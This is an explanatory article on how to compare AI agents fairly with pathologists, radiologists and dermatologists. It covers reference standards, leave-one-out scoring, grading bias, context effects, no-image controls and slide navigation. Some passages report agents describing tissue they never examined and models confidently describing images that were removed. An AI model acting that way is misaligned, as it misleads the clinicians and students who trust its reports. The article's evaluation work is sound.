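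Tissue diagnoses are harder to check independently, because other specialties rely on the pathologist's reading as proof. Bertram and colleagues note that a true gold standard may not exist for tissue slides. Researchers can still give the person who sets the reference answers more evidence than the test provides. In *DALPHIN*, the contributing pathologists had the entire slide, the clinical background and the results of any further tests, while the readers saw only selected images.

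The comparison becomes circular when the specialists being tested also help set the reference answers. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, three retina specialists labelled photographs of the back of the eye. Where all three agreed, their label became the reference answer. Where they disagreed, they looked again, and a senior ophthalmologist settled any remaining disagreements. The researchers then used the specialists' initial labels to measure human performance. The specialists were therefore right by definition on every photograph where all three had initially agreed, and an AI system that spotted something they had all missed would have been marked wrong.

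Ndiaye and colleagues counted a finding as abnormal if at least half of all observers, including the AI, had called it abnormal. If three of five radiologists call a finding normal, but the other two and the AI call it abnormal, the vote is tied and the finding counts as abnormal. The AI's own vote then makes its answer correct and the three radiologists' answer wrong. Joslyn and colleagues criticise this as circular. The rule favoured every observer to some extent, since each radiologist also had a vote, but a vote for the AI is harder to defend when the study is testing the AI.

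### Scoring dermatologists against each other

When expert opinion is the only standard available, leave-one-out comparison avoids scoring experts against answers they helped set. Researchers remove one expert from the panel, use the remaining experts' answers as the reference, and score both the removed expert and the AI against it. They repeat this for each expert on the panel.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used the method on photographs people had taken of their own skin. They came from SCIN, a public collection of 5,033 cases contributed by volunteers who answered web advertisements. Up to three US board-certified dermatologists had reviewed each case, and each dermatologist gave up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood.

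Suppose dermatologist A lists eczema, then ringworm; B lists only eczema; and C lists psoriasis, then eczema. The model lists psoriasis, eczema and ringworm, in that order. The scoring combines two dermatologists' lists by giving 1 point to a first choice, ½ to a second and ⅓ to a third.

| Left out | Combined points of the other two | Left-out dermatologist's first choice | Model's first choice |
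|---|---|---|---|
| A | eczema 1.5, psoriasis 1 | eczema: match | psoriasis: no match |
| B | eczema 1.5, psoriasis 1, ringworm 0.5 | eczema: match | psoriasis: no match |
| C | eczema 2, ringworm 0.5 | psoriasis: no match | psoriasis: no match |

Under this strict rule, the dermatologists score two out of three and the model scores zero. Under a looser rule, a list counts as correct if any diagnosis on it also appears on the list of at least one of the other two dermatologists. To keep the comparison fair, the model may give only as many diagnoses as the left-out dermatologist gave, which is two when A or C is left out and one when B is. The dermatologists and the model then both score three out of three, so the 67-point gap disappears even though the answers are the same.

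Dolphin and Knowles applied four such rules to 78 cases, which gave 234 comparisons (three per case). They tested each model twice, first with the photographs alone and then with added details such as age, symptoms, body site and how long the problem had lasted. The table gives each model's two percentages in that order.

| Rule for a match | Left-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
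|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% / 64.5% | 56.8% / 64.1% | 55.1% / 53.0% |
| First diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% / 50.6% | 43.2% / 50.0% | 34.2% / 39.3% |
| Any diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% / 27.3% | 24.8% / 26.1% | 19.2% / 20.5% |
| First diagnosis is the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% / 25.1% | 21.8% / 22.6% | 17.1% / 22.2% |

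With photographs alone, Gemini matched the dermatologists on the two stricter rules and trailed by three and six points on the looser ones. Its lead on the last rule was one comparison out of 234.

The stricter rules are also less informative than they look. Under the third rule, a left-out dermatologist can score only if all three dermatologists listed the same condition, so a score of 30.8% means this happened in 24 of the 78 cases. In the other 54, all three scored zero whatever the true diagnosis was, because the rule measures agreement. A model could beat the dermatologists by always giving the answer dermatologists most often give, without being better at diagnosis. Gemini's result is best read as showing that it agreed with pairs of dermatologists about as often as a third dermatologist did, and that these dermatologists often disagreed.

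The added details helped Claude on all four rules and hurt Gemini on all four, by 3.5 to 4.5 points. GPT-4o-mini improved on three and got slightly worse on one. Dolphin and Knowles do not explain why a patient's age and symptoms, which one would expect to help, made Gemini worse. The three models received identical instructions, so the differences must come from the models or from chance, which could well account for a few points in 78 cases.

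The models' confidence ratings were a poor guide to the quality of their answers. Each model rated its confidence from one to five. Every model averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 for its first diagnosis, and the ratings barely correlated with how sure the dermatologists had been about the same cases. Of the diagnoses Gemini rated five, 67% were also listed by at least one of the three dermatologists, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini.

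The 78 cases are not a representative sample. The public version of SCIN combines the three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list without saying who gave which. Dolphin and Knowles reasoned that each dermatologist had listed diagnoses in descending order of confidence, so a rise in confidence must mark the start of the next dermatologist's list. For example, ratings of 4, 2, 5, 3, 4 would split into (4, 2), (5, 3) and (4). The method fails when the next dermatologist starts with an equal or lower rating, and it gave a valid split for only 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists had considered good enough to grade. In these 78 cases, the dermatologists were less sure and named more conditions than in the rest, so both sides would probably have scored higher on the full set.

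Dolphin and Knowles chose low- and mid-priced models and describe their results as a floor on what AI could do at the time.

### Mistakes in the reference answers and in the grading

Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong. A reader who gives the true diagnosis every time scores only 95%, because they disagree with those answers. A second reader who gets the other 95% of cases right but repeats the reference's mistakes scores 100%, and so ranks above the first reader despite being less accurate.

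Errors in the reference answers matter little when the gap between specialist and agent is large. If the reference is wrong in 5% of cases, a specialist is right in 90% and an agent in 30%, and neither repeats the reference's mistakes, their measured scores fall to 85.5% and 28.5%, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 57. Between two strong readers, however, these errors can decide which one scores higher. Specialists may also benefit from having the same training as the people who set the answers, because they may make the same mistakes.

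Grading can also introduce bias, because a grader who knows which answers came from an AI may be stricter or more lenient with them. The remedy is blinded grading, in which someone mixes the human and AI answers and removes anything that identifies their origin. Bertram and colleagues also recommend deciding before the study what will count as agreement, including which names are synonyms.

Automatic grading is blind but imprecise. Dolphin and Knowles used a program to match the models' wording to SCIN's 370 categories. When Claude was given only photographs, the program could not match about a tenth of its diagnoses, often because they were too specific, and every unmatched diagnosis counted as wrong. They estimate that this lowered Claude's score by about five points on the strictest rule.

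### The pilot's one pathologist

In the veterinary pilot, one board-certified pathologist supplied the human baseline, and at least one other had set the reference answers. This separation avoids the circularity of the eye study, provided the baseline pathologist had never seen the cases before. Aubreville and colleagues do not say whether this was so, and the slides belonged to a teaching panel that other pathologists may have used. They also do not mention blinded grading, which would have been hard because the agents returned long structured answers in a fixed format.

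This one pathologist's 30 correct diagnoses are enough to show that the slides contained the information a trained person needs to name most of the diseases, so blurred scans or impossible cases did not cause the agents' failure.

The same score doesn't measure how well veterinary pathologists do in general, because another specialist might have got 26 or 34 right. The veterinary radiologists' scores spanned nearly nine points, which suggests that such differences are realistic, though their task was different.

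A board-certified pathologist also does not represent the students and practitioners who consult chatbots, the people Aubreville and colleagues had in mind when they chose general-purpose products. A general practitioner would presumably have diagnosed fewer of the slides correctly, perhaps far fewer. The pilot shows that the agents were a poor substitute for a pathologist, but not whether they did worse than their intended users would have.

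Errors in the reference answers may have lowered the pathologist's score slightly. If 5% of the answers were wrong, that would be about two of the 35 cases, and the pathologist missed only five with the slide alone. Two of those five were disagreements about whether the growth was benign or malignant. The recorded diagnosis is probably right in most such cases, but the study reports no follow-up of the animals that could confirm it.

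The pathologist read the slides twice, presumably first without and then with the organ and signalment, and the score rose from 30 to 31. Memory could have affected the second reading. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists each read ten chest X-rays and, at least a day later, looked at 12 more, half of which showed patients from the first session. The radiologists said they remembered 50.0% of the repeated patients, but also 20.2% of the patients they had never seen.

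The pathologist in the pilot saw the identical slides again, whereas the repeated X-rays were later images of the same patients. That should make the slides easier to recognize, but there were 35 of them to remember instead of ten X-rays. The length of the interval between readings, which Aubreville and colleagues do not report, would also matter. The usual precaution is a washout period, a gap long enough for the reader to forget. In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) reviewed published experiments with human readers. Of the 68 whose designs left room for memory effects, 46 had used a time gap.

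If the slide-only reading came first, memory cannot have affected it or the 80-point gap. Memory could have affected the second score, because a pathologist who recognised a slide might have repeated the first diagnosis without weighing the new information, or might have done better after thinking about the case between readings.

Even if memory played no part, a net improvement of one case could not show whether the organ and signalment helped. Bertram and colleagues, who include two of the pilot's three authors, found that veterinary pathologists who read the same slide twice under a microscope repeated their diagnosis in 93.2% of cases for tumours of epithelial and connective tissue, but in only 82.5% for round cell tumours, which look much alike. At those rates, a pathologist would change between two and six diagnoses out of 35 just by reading the slides again.

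A better baseline for these slides would use several pathologists from other institutions, divided into two groups. One group would see only the slides, and the other would also be given the organ and signalment. No one would see a slide twice, and the spread of results within each group would show how much specialists differ.

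## What the agent and the specialist are told

ChatGPT's score in the veterinary pilot rose from 2 correct diagnoses to 10 and then to 24 as Aubreville and colleagues changed what they gave it. Such changes can show why an agent fails, but only if researchers make them one at a time, because otherwise they can't tell which change mattered. They therefore keep the cases, the model and the marking the same, add or remove one piece of information, and attribute the difference in score to that piece.

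Total scores can also hide changes on individual questions. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing examinations for health professions, once with the images and once without. They counted how many questions each model answered correctly both times, only with the images, only without them, or neither time. The images raised the accuracy of Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, by only 0.3 percentage points. But the model got 8.3% of the questions right only with the images and 8.0% right only without them, so its result changed on about one question in six.

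Some of a model's answers would change between runs even with the same prompt, and repeating each condition shows how many. The pilot reports only the total number of correct answers for each condition, so the two cases that ChatGPT got right from the slide alone may not be among the ten it got right with more information.

### Case information and instructions

Case information consists of facts about the patient, such as the organ, the animal's age or the image itself. Instructions tell the model what to do with those facts. They can change a score without adding anything about the patient:

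- An assigned role, such as "you are a radiologist", may change the vocabulary and caution of an answer.
- A demand for one answer turns "I don't know" into a guess, which will sometimes be right.
- Example answers show the expected format and level of detail, but may also hint at which diagnoses the test favours.
- Diagnostic criteria supply knowledge that a specialist has to bring from training.

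In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on Japan's board examination for diagnostic radiologists. Their prompt told the model that it was a radiologist about to take the examination and had to choose an answer even if it was unsure. Requiring an answer matters when researchers remove the images. Xun and colleagues found that GPT-5 models sometimes declined to answer without them, and if a refusal counts as wrong, the images seem more valuable than they would if the model had guessed.

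The pilot's prompt came close to supplying criteria. It listed 13 descriptions for the agent to write, including one of "malignancy criteria" such as the variation between nuclei and the number of dividing cells. The prompt therefore identified which features to look for, but not what they would imply.

Even an instruction about answer format can determine a result. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they shortened the question and dropped the instruction to reply with a single word, the general-purpose model Mistral-Small-4 gave a usable answer in one of 452 cases, mostly because its explanations ran past the length limit. Qwen3-VL, another general-purpose model, still answered every time.

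Instructions also affect what people report. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, including one in which six readers examined the same 79 MRI scans of the neck twice. The readers never described the abnormality the researchers were interested in when the request gave only the patient's symptoms, but always did when the request asked about it. A comparison is therefore unfair if the specialist and the agent see the same image but only the agent is asked a specific question about it.

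### What changed between the pilot's conditions

The agent was told the organ and the signalment in condition B but not in condition A. These facts could have helped it interpret the slide by indicating what the tissue should look like. They also narrow the list of likely diagnoses, because each organ and species has its own common tumours. If the most common tumour for the stated organ and species was the right answer in a quarter of the 35 cases, an agent that always named it would get about nine right without opening a slide, almost as many as ChatGPT's ten. The true share is unknown, and could be lower in a panel that teachers chose for its interesting cases.

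Aubreville and colleagues observed something close to this strategy. The agents tended to name a tumour that was common for the animal and organ but was not the one on the slide.

ChatGPT's descriptions of the tissue also improved, from 119 correct out of 455 to 185, but the gains were uneven. Correct descriptions of invasion rose from 7 to 18 of the 35 cases, of the border from 4 to 14, and of the growth pattern from 5 to 16. Those of the nuclei rose only from 17 to 18, and those of the nucleoli stayed at 12. Knowing the organ may have helped ChatGPT make sense of the low-magnification view, or ChatGPT may have described a typical tumour of that organ without looking more carefully. The uneven gains don't show which happened. Guesswork might be expected to improve the descriptions of cells as well, but some features are easier to predict from the organ than others.

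Surfer received the same facts but went only from one correct diagnosis to three, although it matched ChatGPT when both worked from written descriptions. Knowing the organ and signalment is therefore not enough for every capable model to reach ten. ChatGPT may have got more from the slides or been better at guessing from the species and organ.

The step from B to C changed even more. The researchers took away the slide, supplied a pathologist's description and, apparently, withheld the signalment. The pathologist's wording may have helped, since a technical phrase can come close to naming the disease. The researchers do not report whether the pathologist knew the diagnosis when writing. If so, the description may also have emphasised the features that pointed to it.

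ChatGPT's rise from 10 to 24 therefore measures the combined value of the pathologist's searching, seeing and describing, so it doesn't show which of these the model had failed to do. Each agent also missed 11 cases in condition C, where the descriptions contained every feature needed for the diagnosis, so trouble with the slides can't explain those failures.

### The missing controls

A few more conditions, using the same 35 cases, would separate these explanations.

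| Control | Compare with | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Organ and signalment, no slide | Condition B | How many of the ten correct diagnoses the agent could reach without seeing any tissue |
| Slide and written description together | Condition C | Whether the agent's own view of the slide adds to the description or misleads it |
| A pathologist given only the description | The agents in condition C | The accuracy gap in naming a disease from a description |
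| Slide with a deliberately wrong organ or history | Condition B | Whether the agent follows the tissue or the text when they conflict |

The test without a slide would be the easiest to run, since the agent would not need the viewer. If ChatGPT still got about ten right, the slides probably contributed almost nothing in condition B. If it got two or three right, most of the improvement must have depended on combining the facts with the image.

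Giving a pathologist only the descriptions would also test the descriptions themselves. If the pathologist named 33 of the 35 diseases, the agents' score of 24 would suggest a weakness in their diagnostic reasoning or knowledge. If the pathologist also named only about 24, the descriptions would be less complete than the researchers believed, or some of the reference answers might be wrong.

Giving a specialist the wrong organ label should be a fair test of whether they notice the error, because the pilot's pathologist recognised the organ from the slide alone in 32 of 35 cases. ChatGPT recognised it in only ten and might well accept a false label. Such a test should also include correct labels, so that neither the specialist nor the agent learns to distrust every label.

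### Questions that models answer without the image

Hirano and colleagues ran the equivalent of the missing no-slide control on 233 radiology questions, each with one to four images and five possible answers. OpenAI's o3 got 168 right (72%) with the images and 156 right (67%) without them.

A difference of that size could easily be chance. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the images had no effect, was 0.126. Given that value, o3 must have got 32 questions right only with the images and 20 only without them. Some of those 52 changes may have been random, but the researchers did not test how much the answers varied between runs.

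Images significantly improved the scores of two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 59% to 70%) and GPT-4.5 (from 59% to 67%). With images, o3 scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but adding them raised Gemini's score more. Two radiologists who rated the models' explanations without knowing which model had written them also tended to prefer Gemini's.

o3's 72% is a poor measure of how well it reads scans, because it scored 67% without seeing them. When a question describes the patient and lists five answers, a knowledgeable reader can often work out the likely one even without the image. The small difference between the scores therefore does not show that o3 was unable to read scans. No radiologist answered the questions without the images, so it is unknown how much a specialist's score would drop.

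Newer models behave similarly on many tests. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. Two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy with images. On a separate set of 200 questions with no images, the models they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average.

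Whether researchers tell a model that an image is missing also affects its accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image silently. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes the model more cautious, so it relies less on patterns in the questions. Hirano and colleagues told their models there would be no images, so o3 might have scored above 67% if they had removed the images silently. A no-slide test of the pilot's agents should ideally try both telling the agents that the slide is missing and removing it silently.

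The share of its accuracy that a model keeps without images can exaggerate the problem, because some of that accuracy is luck. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them keeps three-quarters of its accuracy, but random guessing would score 50%. Asadi and colleagues also tried discarding every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this removed 77% of the questions and reduced GPT-5.1's score from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter removes questions that models guessed correctly as well as those they could answer from the text, so the remaining scores are too low to measure visual ability. The researchers recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

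In their most striking result, they trained a small language model that could not process images on the text of about 573,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on questions it had not seen before. The radiologists had the X-rays, but they had not studied half a million questions written in the same way. Such training also provides information, about patterns in the test's questions, and a comparison that gives it to only one side measures something other than medical skill.

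Some benchmarks are harder to answer without the images. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI questions, reports that accuracy fell close to chance without them. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested a model trained on surgical questions. Without the image, the model's score for naming the surgeon's action fell only from 79.4 to 72.6, but questions that required it to work out spatial relationships depended much more on the image.

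Xun and colleagues found large differences between professions. Commercial models gained only 5.7 points from the images on physicians' questions, but 39.8 on public health nurses' questions. The physicians' questions often described the patient in enough detail to suggest the answer, while the nurses' questions relied on charts and tables whose contents could not be inferred from the text. A claim that a model "uses the image" therefore needs testing on the particular task, and reading tumour slides would need its own test because it differs from all of these tasks.

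### Swapping one patient's image for another's

One weakness of removing the image is that a model may fall back on a default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three systems that normally used the image said "no" every time they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy then depended on how many of the correct answers were "no", so it was not evidence of how they read X-rays.

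Swapping avoids this problem because the model still gets a real X-ray. If the question was whether a patient had fluid around the lungs, the researchers substituted an X-ray from a patient with the opposite answer. Four systems used the images, but not reliably. They changed 48% to 60% of their previously correct answers after these swaps, and 18% to 26% when the new patient had the same condition and the answer should have stayed the same.

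LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Its accuracy alone would not have revealed this. It scored 47.9% across all 2,548 questions, and Mistral-Small-4 scored 46.6%. A medical language model that received only the text scored higher than both, at 55.3%.

The researchers also gave altered X-rays to radiologists, which few such studies do. On 200 original X-rays, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The researchers then blacked out the area that showed the finding. One radiologist changed 38% of their correct answers, and the other changed only 13%. So an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a reader ignored the image, because the rest of the image may contain enough clues.

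In the pilot, a swap would pair the same organ and signalment with another animal's slide, preferably of a different tumour from that organ. If the agent repeated its diagnosis, the text probably determined it.

### Separating what a model sees from what it can work out

*AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models under a fuller set of conditions on a task outside medicine, judging whether a picture suited a particular purpose. In one case, a moonlit scene with rabbits and tea looked right for the Chinese Mid-Autumn Festival, but its characters came from Japanese fan culture, so the correct answer was no.

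The researchers gave each model 100 cases in four versions: the question alone, the question with a neutral description of the picture, the question with the same description but the decisive detail made explicit, and the question with the picture itself. The table shows the number of correct answers for each version.

| Model | Question alone | Neutral description | Decisive detail made explicit | Picture |
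|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 86 | 90 | 86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 77 | 84 | 71 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 44 | 78 | 88 | 52 |
| ArtiMuse | 16 | 32 | 47 | 20 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 61, so no model could do well from the wording of the question alone. Gemini did equally well with the picture and with the neutral description, which suggests that it could get the information it needed from the picture. Qwen did 26 points better with the description, from which it could usually reach the right judgement, than with the picture, where it often failed.

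ArtiMuse, a model built to assess art, got fewer than half of the cases right even when the decisive detail was made explicit, so at least part of its difficulty was in using the evidence.

Hu and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove what caused each error. Qwen's results also need careful interpretation because the researchers used that model while building the benchmark to spot cases that were trivial or had shortcuts. Human reviewers made the final decisions, but this screening could still have removed pictures that were easy for Qwen and so lowered its score with images.

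A second experiment also makes the contrast less clear. The researchers edited 36 pictures so that the right answer changed from no to yes. Despite its score of 86, Gemini changed its answer correctly in only ten cases, while Qwen did so in eleven.

The same design would suit the pilot. A neutral description might be "sheets of round cells with little cytoplasm", and a fuller one would add the feature that distinguishes between two tumours. The pilot's descriptions were probably closer to the fuller version, since they contained everything needed for the diagnosis. ChatGPT's scores of 10 with the slide and 24 with the description resemble Qwen's pattern more than Gemini's, but the comparison is loose because Qwen received a single picture, while ChatGPT had to move around a whole slide.

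Images selected by an expert leave the model less work than a whole slide but more than a description. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 720 radiology cases, first with the patient's history alone and then with key images chosen by a radiologist. Two radiologists graded the diagnoses from 0 to 3. The key images raised every model's average score, by 20% to 139%.

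For 360 of the cases, the researchers also supplied the complete scans as video. All eight models that could process the video scored 5% to 31% lower with it than with the key images. The complete scans contained more information about the patient, but they did not show which parts the radiologist had judged important. The key images, like the pilot's descriptions, gave the models the results of expert work.

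### How context changes a specialist's reading

Specialists also read images differently when they know more about the patient. Castillo and colleagues concluded that clinical information generally makes radiologists more accurate. In another review, by Kehn Yapp and colleagues, knowing a patient's history improved performance in 15 of 22 studies, according to Radiology Business.

The gains from clinical information are often modest. Castillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven readers looked for subtle fractures and dislocations in 50 X-rays. Knowing exactly where the patient had symptoms raised their accuracy from 72.3% to 80.3%. Another experiment, with five readers and 247 chest X-rays, found no significant difference. *Radiology reporting* cites a study in which five experienced radiologists' average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. The pilot's pathologist gained 3 points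 from being told the organ and signalment, which is in line with these results, while ChatGPT gained 23 points.

*Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* suggests that experienced readers benefit less from clinical information than trainees do, although it compared only two experienced radiologists with one resident. If so, the choice of human expert affects how much the gap between human and agent shrinks when both get more information. A resident might have gained more than the pilot's pathologist did.

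The timing of the information can show how it helps. In a 1994 experiment by Berbaum and others, nine readers interpreted 64 X-rays of children. Their accuracy score was 0.745 when they received the patient's history before looking, 0.693 when they received it afterwards and 0.675 when they received none. The difference between the last two was not significant. The history seems to have changed what the readers noticed, because if it had only narrowed the likely diagnoses, it should have helped almost as much afterwards.

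Researchers could run the same test on an agent by having it examine and describe the slide before they reveal the organ and signalment and ask for a diagnosis. If it still got about ten cases right, these facts were probably helping it choose between diagnoses. If its score stayed near two, it had probably needed them while examining the slide.

Context can mislead people as well. Castillo and colleagues include a study of 100 CT reports in which five requests contained wrong information, and three of those five reports became less accurate after the radiologists read the request. In another study, four radiologists looked at children's chest X-rays that were normal but hard to judge. They reported significantly more signs of disease when the accompanying history suggested an airway infection.

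The best-known experiments on this problem come from forensic science. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study by the psychologist Itiel Dror, in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Dror and Hampikian found a similar effect in DNA analysts interpreting an ambiguous sample. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, a later review counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed contextual bias.

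Some laboratories now withhold information that an examiner does not need for the task. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the debate over this practice. Critics of the practice say that context makes decisions more accurate overall. Bill Thompson replies with a mathematical model of forensic decisions in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. In the model, even a small drop in the evidence examiners require can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

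The argument for withholding context is weaker in diagnosis than in forensics. A court weighs a confession separately, so if the confession also sways the fingerprint examiner, the court counts it twice. A pathologist's job, however, is to combine the tissue with facts such as the animal's age and species, which make some tumours more likely than others. A referring vet's suspected diagnosis is more like the confession. It may be correct, but a pathologist who relies on it can't independently confirm it.

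Context may not affect agents as it affects people. Dolphin and Knowles found that patient details helped one leading model and hurt another on photographs of skin.

### Equal information or normal working information

Giving the agent and the specialist the same information is the right choice when the question is which one makes better use of it. If only the specialist knew the organ, part of the gap between their results would reflect that advantage.

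But giving both sides equal information can create a situation that neither would meet in practice. A laboratory normally tells the pathologist which organ a sample came from, and the pathologist can ask for further stains or a fuller history. A student who consults a chatbot would probably mention the species and organ too. Condition A in the pilot is therefore useful for studying what an agent can recognise without help, but a poor guide to everyday use. Condition B is closer to practice for both sides, so its 60-point gap is the better figure to quote to someone considering such an agent.

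The same information may also help one side more than the other. Pathologists have spent years learning from tissue, whereas language models have learned mostly from text, so a slide alone favours the pathologist, while a written description may favour the agent. Giving the description to both or to neither would treat them equally, but the two choices could produce very different gaps in performance.

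If either the agent or the specialist may use outside sources, the other should be able to as well, unless the researchers want to measure the value of access to them. The human readers in *DALPHIN* could consult textbooks and articles, and ChatGPT's agent had a web browser. The pilot's paper does not report whether the agent searched for anything beyond the slide viewer or whether the pathologist could look things up.

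Where resources allow, researchers should test the agent and the specialist twice, once with equal information and once with what each would normally have. A veterinary pathologist would normally have the request form and the option of further stains, while the agent would have whatever its likely users would think to type. A realistic test would also include a few request forms with mistakes, because both specialists and agents will encounter them.

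## Whether the agent looked at the right part of the image

A reader can see all of a photograph or a single X-ray at once, but has to search a whole-slide image for the diagnostic tissue. Knowing the organ and species will not help an agent much if it never views the tumour at a useful magnification.

### From the overview to the cells

Take a hypothetical slide of 100,000 by 80,000 pixels and a screen of 1,000 by 800. At full detail, the slide fills 100 × 100, or 10,000, screens. An agent reads it in a loop:

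1. The viewer fits the whole slide on one screen, and the agent software sends the model a screenshot.
2. The model chooses a region that looks worth examining.
3. It zooms in by clicking, scrolling or dragging.
4. The software sends a new screenshot.
5. The model describes what it sees, then zooms further, moves sideways or goes back out.
6. When it treats the evidence as sufficient, it completes its descriptions and names the disease.

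In the opening view, each pixel on the screen represents 10,000 pixels of the slide. A cell nucleus 40 pixels wide at full detail would be less than half a pixel wide in this view, so the model can't judge nuclei. If each zoom doubles the magnification, reaching full detail takes about seven zooms, and each zoom keeps only a quarter of the previous view on the screen. A wrong first zoom therefore hides three-quarters of the slide until the agent goes back.

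An agent that opens 20 screens at full detail has seen 0.2% of this slide. That can be enough, because much of a slide may be empty glass and the same abnormal cells often recur throughout a tumour. But an agent that stops too early has to answer from a view that doesn't show the cells clearly. According to *JevNavAgent* (2026), models given only a low-resolution overview tend to answer "yes" when asked about small findings they can't make out.

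### What the pilot's agents opened and described

Both agents in the pilot could operate the slide viewer, but Aubreville and colleagues observed that in many cases the agents never inspected the most relevant parts of the slide. The paper does not report how many cases this affected, or whether the agents did better when they opened the right area.

ChatGPT gave 455 descriptions of the tissue in each condition and got 336 wrong in condition A and 270 wrong in condition B. In condition A, it did best on cellularity (how densely the cells are packed), with 18 of 35 correct, followed by the nuclei, with 17. It did worst on the border of the mass and on a group of features that included dead tissue and inflammation, with four correct on each. In condition B, it again did best on cellularity, with 24 correct, and worst on the group that included dead tissue and inflammation, with seven.

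These results give some support to the researchers' hypothesis that finding and describing the diagnostic features was the hardest part. Dead tissue and inflammation can be confined to small patches, and an agent that opens few areas will easily miss them. The agents also never declined to describe a feature, so they presumably gave plausible answers about tissue they had not examined.

The pattern of errors suggests that ChatGPT also misread tissue after opening the right part of the image. The shape of the mass, its border, its invasion of other tissue and its growth pattern are mostly visible at low magnification, so they require the least navigation. ChatGPT described only 23 of 140 of these features correctly in condition A (16%). On the five features of the cells themselves, which require the closest view, it got 61 of 175 right (35%). If the only problem had been failing to zoom in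 on the right place, we would expect it to have done better on the features visible at low magnification. The comparison is rough because some features are easier to guess than others. For example, tumours are often densely cellular. It still suggests that ChatGPT struggled with structures that were on its screen from the beginning.

Recordings of every session would allow a better test. A pathologist could mark the diagnostic areas on each slide, and someone else could check whether the agent had viewed them, then compare its accuracy on slides where it had and slides where it hadn't. Slides on which the tumour is hard to find may also be hard to interpret, so even a clear difference in accuracy would not prove that navigation was the cause.

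### Four failures behind one wrong answer

Suppose a slide of a dog's skin shows a mast cell tumour, whose cells contain fine granules. An agent could get the diagnosis wrong in four ways:

- It never reaches the tumour at a magnification that shows the granules.
- It has the granules on its screen but does not perceive them, and describes the cells as clear.
- It describes the granules but does not know what they imply, and names a different tumour.
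- It identifies the tumour but reports it badly, for example by entering the diagnosis under the wrong slide.

All four count as the same error in an accuracy figure. The pilot used batches of three slides, so an answer could be given for the wrong slide. Surfer named the wrong organ once in condition B, where the prompt had stated the organ, so that error may have been a reporting mistake.

Distinguishing the failures matters because each has a different remedy. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the agent reaches the diagnostic region, *a* its accuracy in those cases, and *g* its accuracy in the others, where it has to guess. Its overall accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*g*. An agent that reaches the region in 40% of cases, with 60% accuracy when it does and 10% when it does not, scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%. An agent that reaches the region in 80% of cases, with 35% accuracy when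 it does and 10% when it does not, also scores 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 30%. Perfect navigation would raise the first agent's score to 60% but the second's to only 35%.

*GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find software defects, measures reaching a defect separately from reporting it. It counts a defect as reached if a place that triggers it appears on the agent's screen, then calculates the share of reached defects that the agent reported. For tissue slides, the definition of "reached" would have to include magnification, because the opening view shows all of the tissue but the cells are too small to see.

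Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviPathBench*, separated finding evidence from reading it on 1,822 slides of human tumours. Ten board-certified pathologists marked diagnostic regions at three magnifications and wrote down what each region showed. The researchers then gave 19 vision-language models different parts of the work:

- When models received the written findings, the leading open-weight ones chose the right conclusion from four options more than 93% of the time.
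- When they received an image of a marked region, the leading open-weight models matched it to the right description from four options more than 50% of the time.
- When they received a description and had to locate the region themselves, the best average overlap with the pathologists' region was below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple rule based on the centre of the search area did better.

Another test used 190 breast cancer slides and gave the models no description to guide them. The models rated areas for signs of tumour, and the software zoomed in on the highest-rated ones. This search kept 52.2% of the tumour areas at low magnification, 18.5% at intermediate and 2.0% at high.

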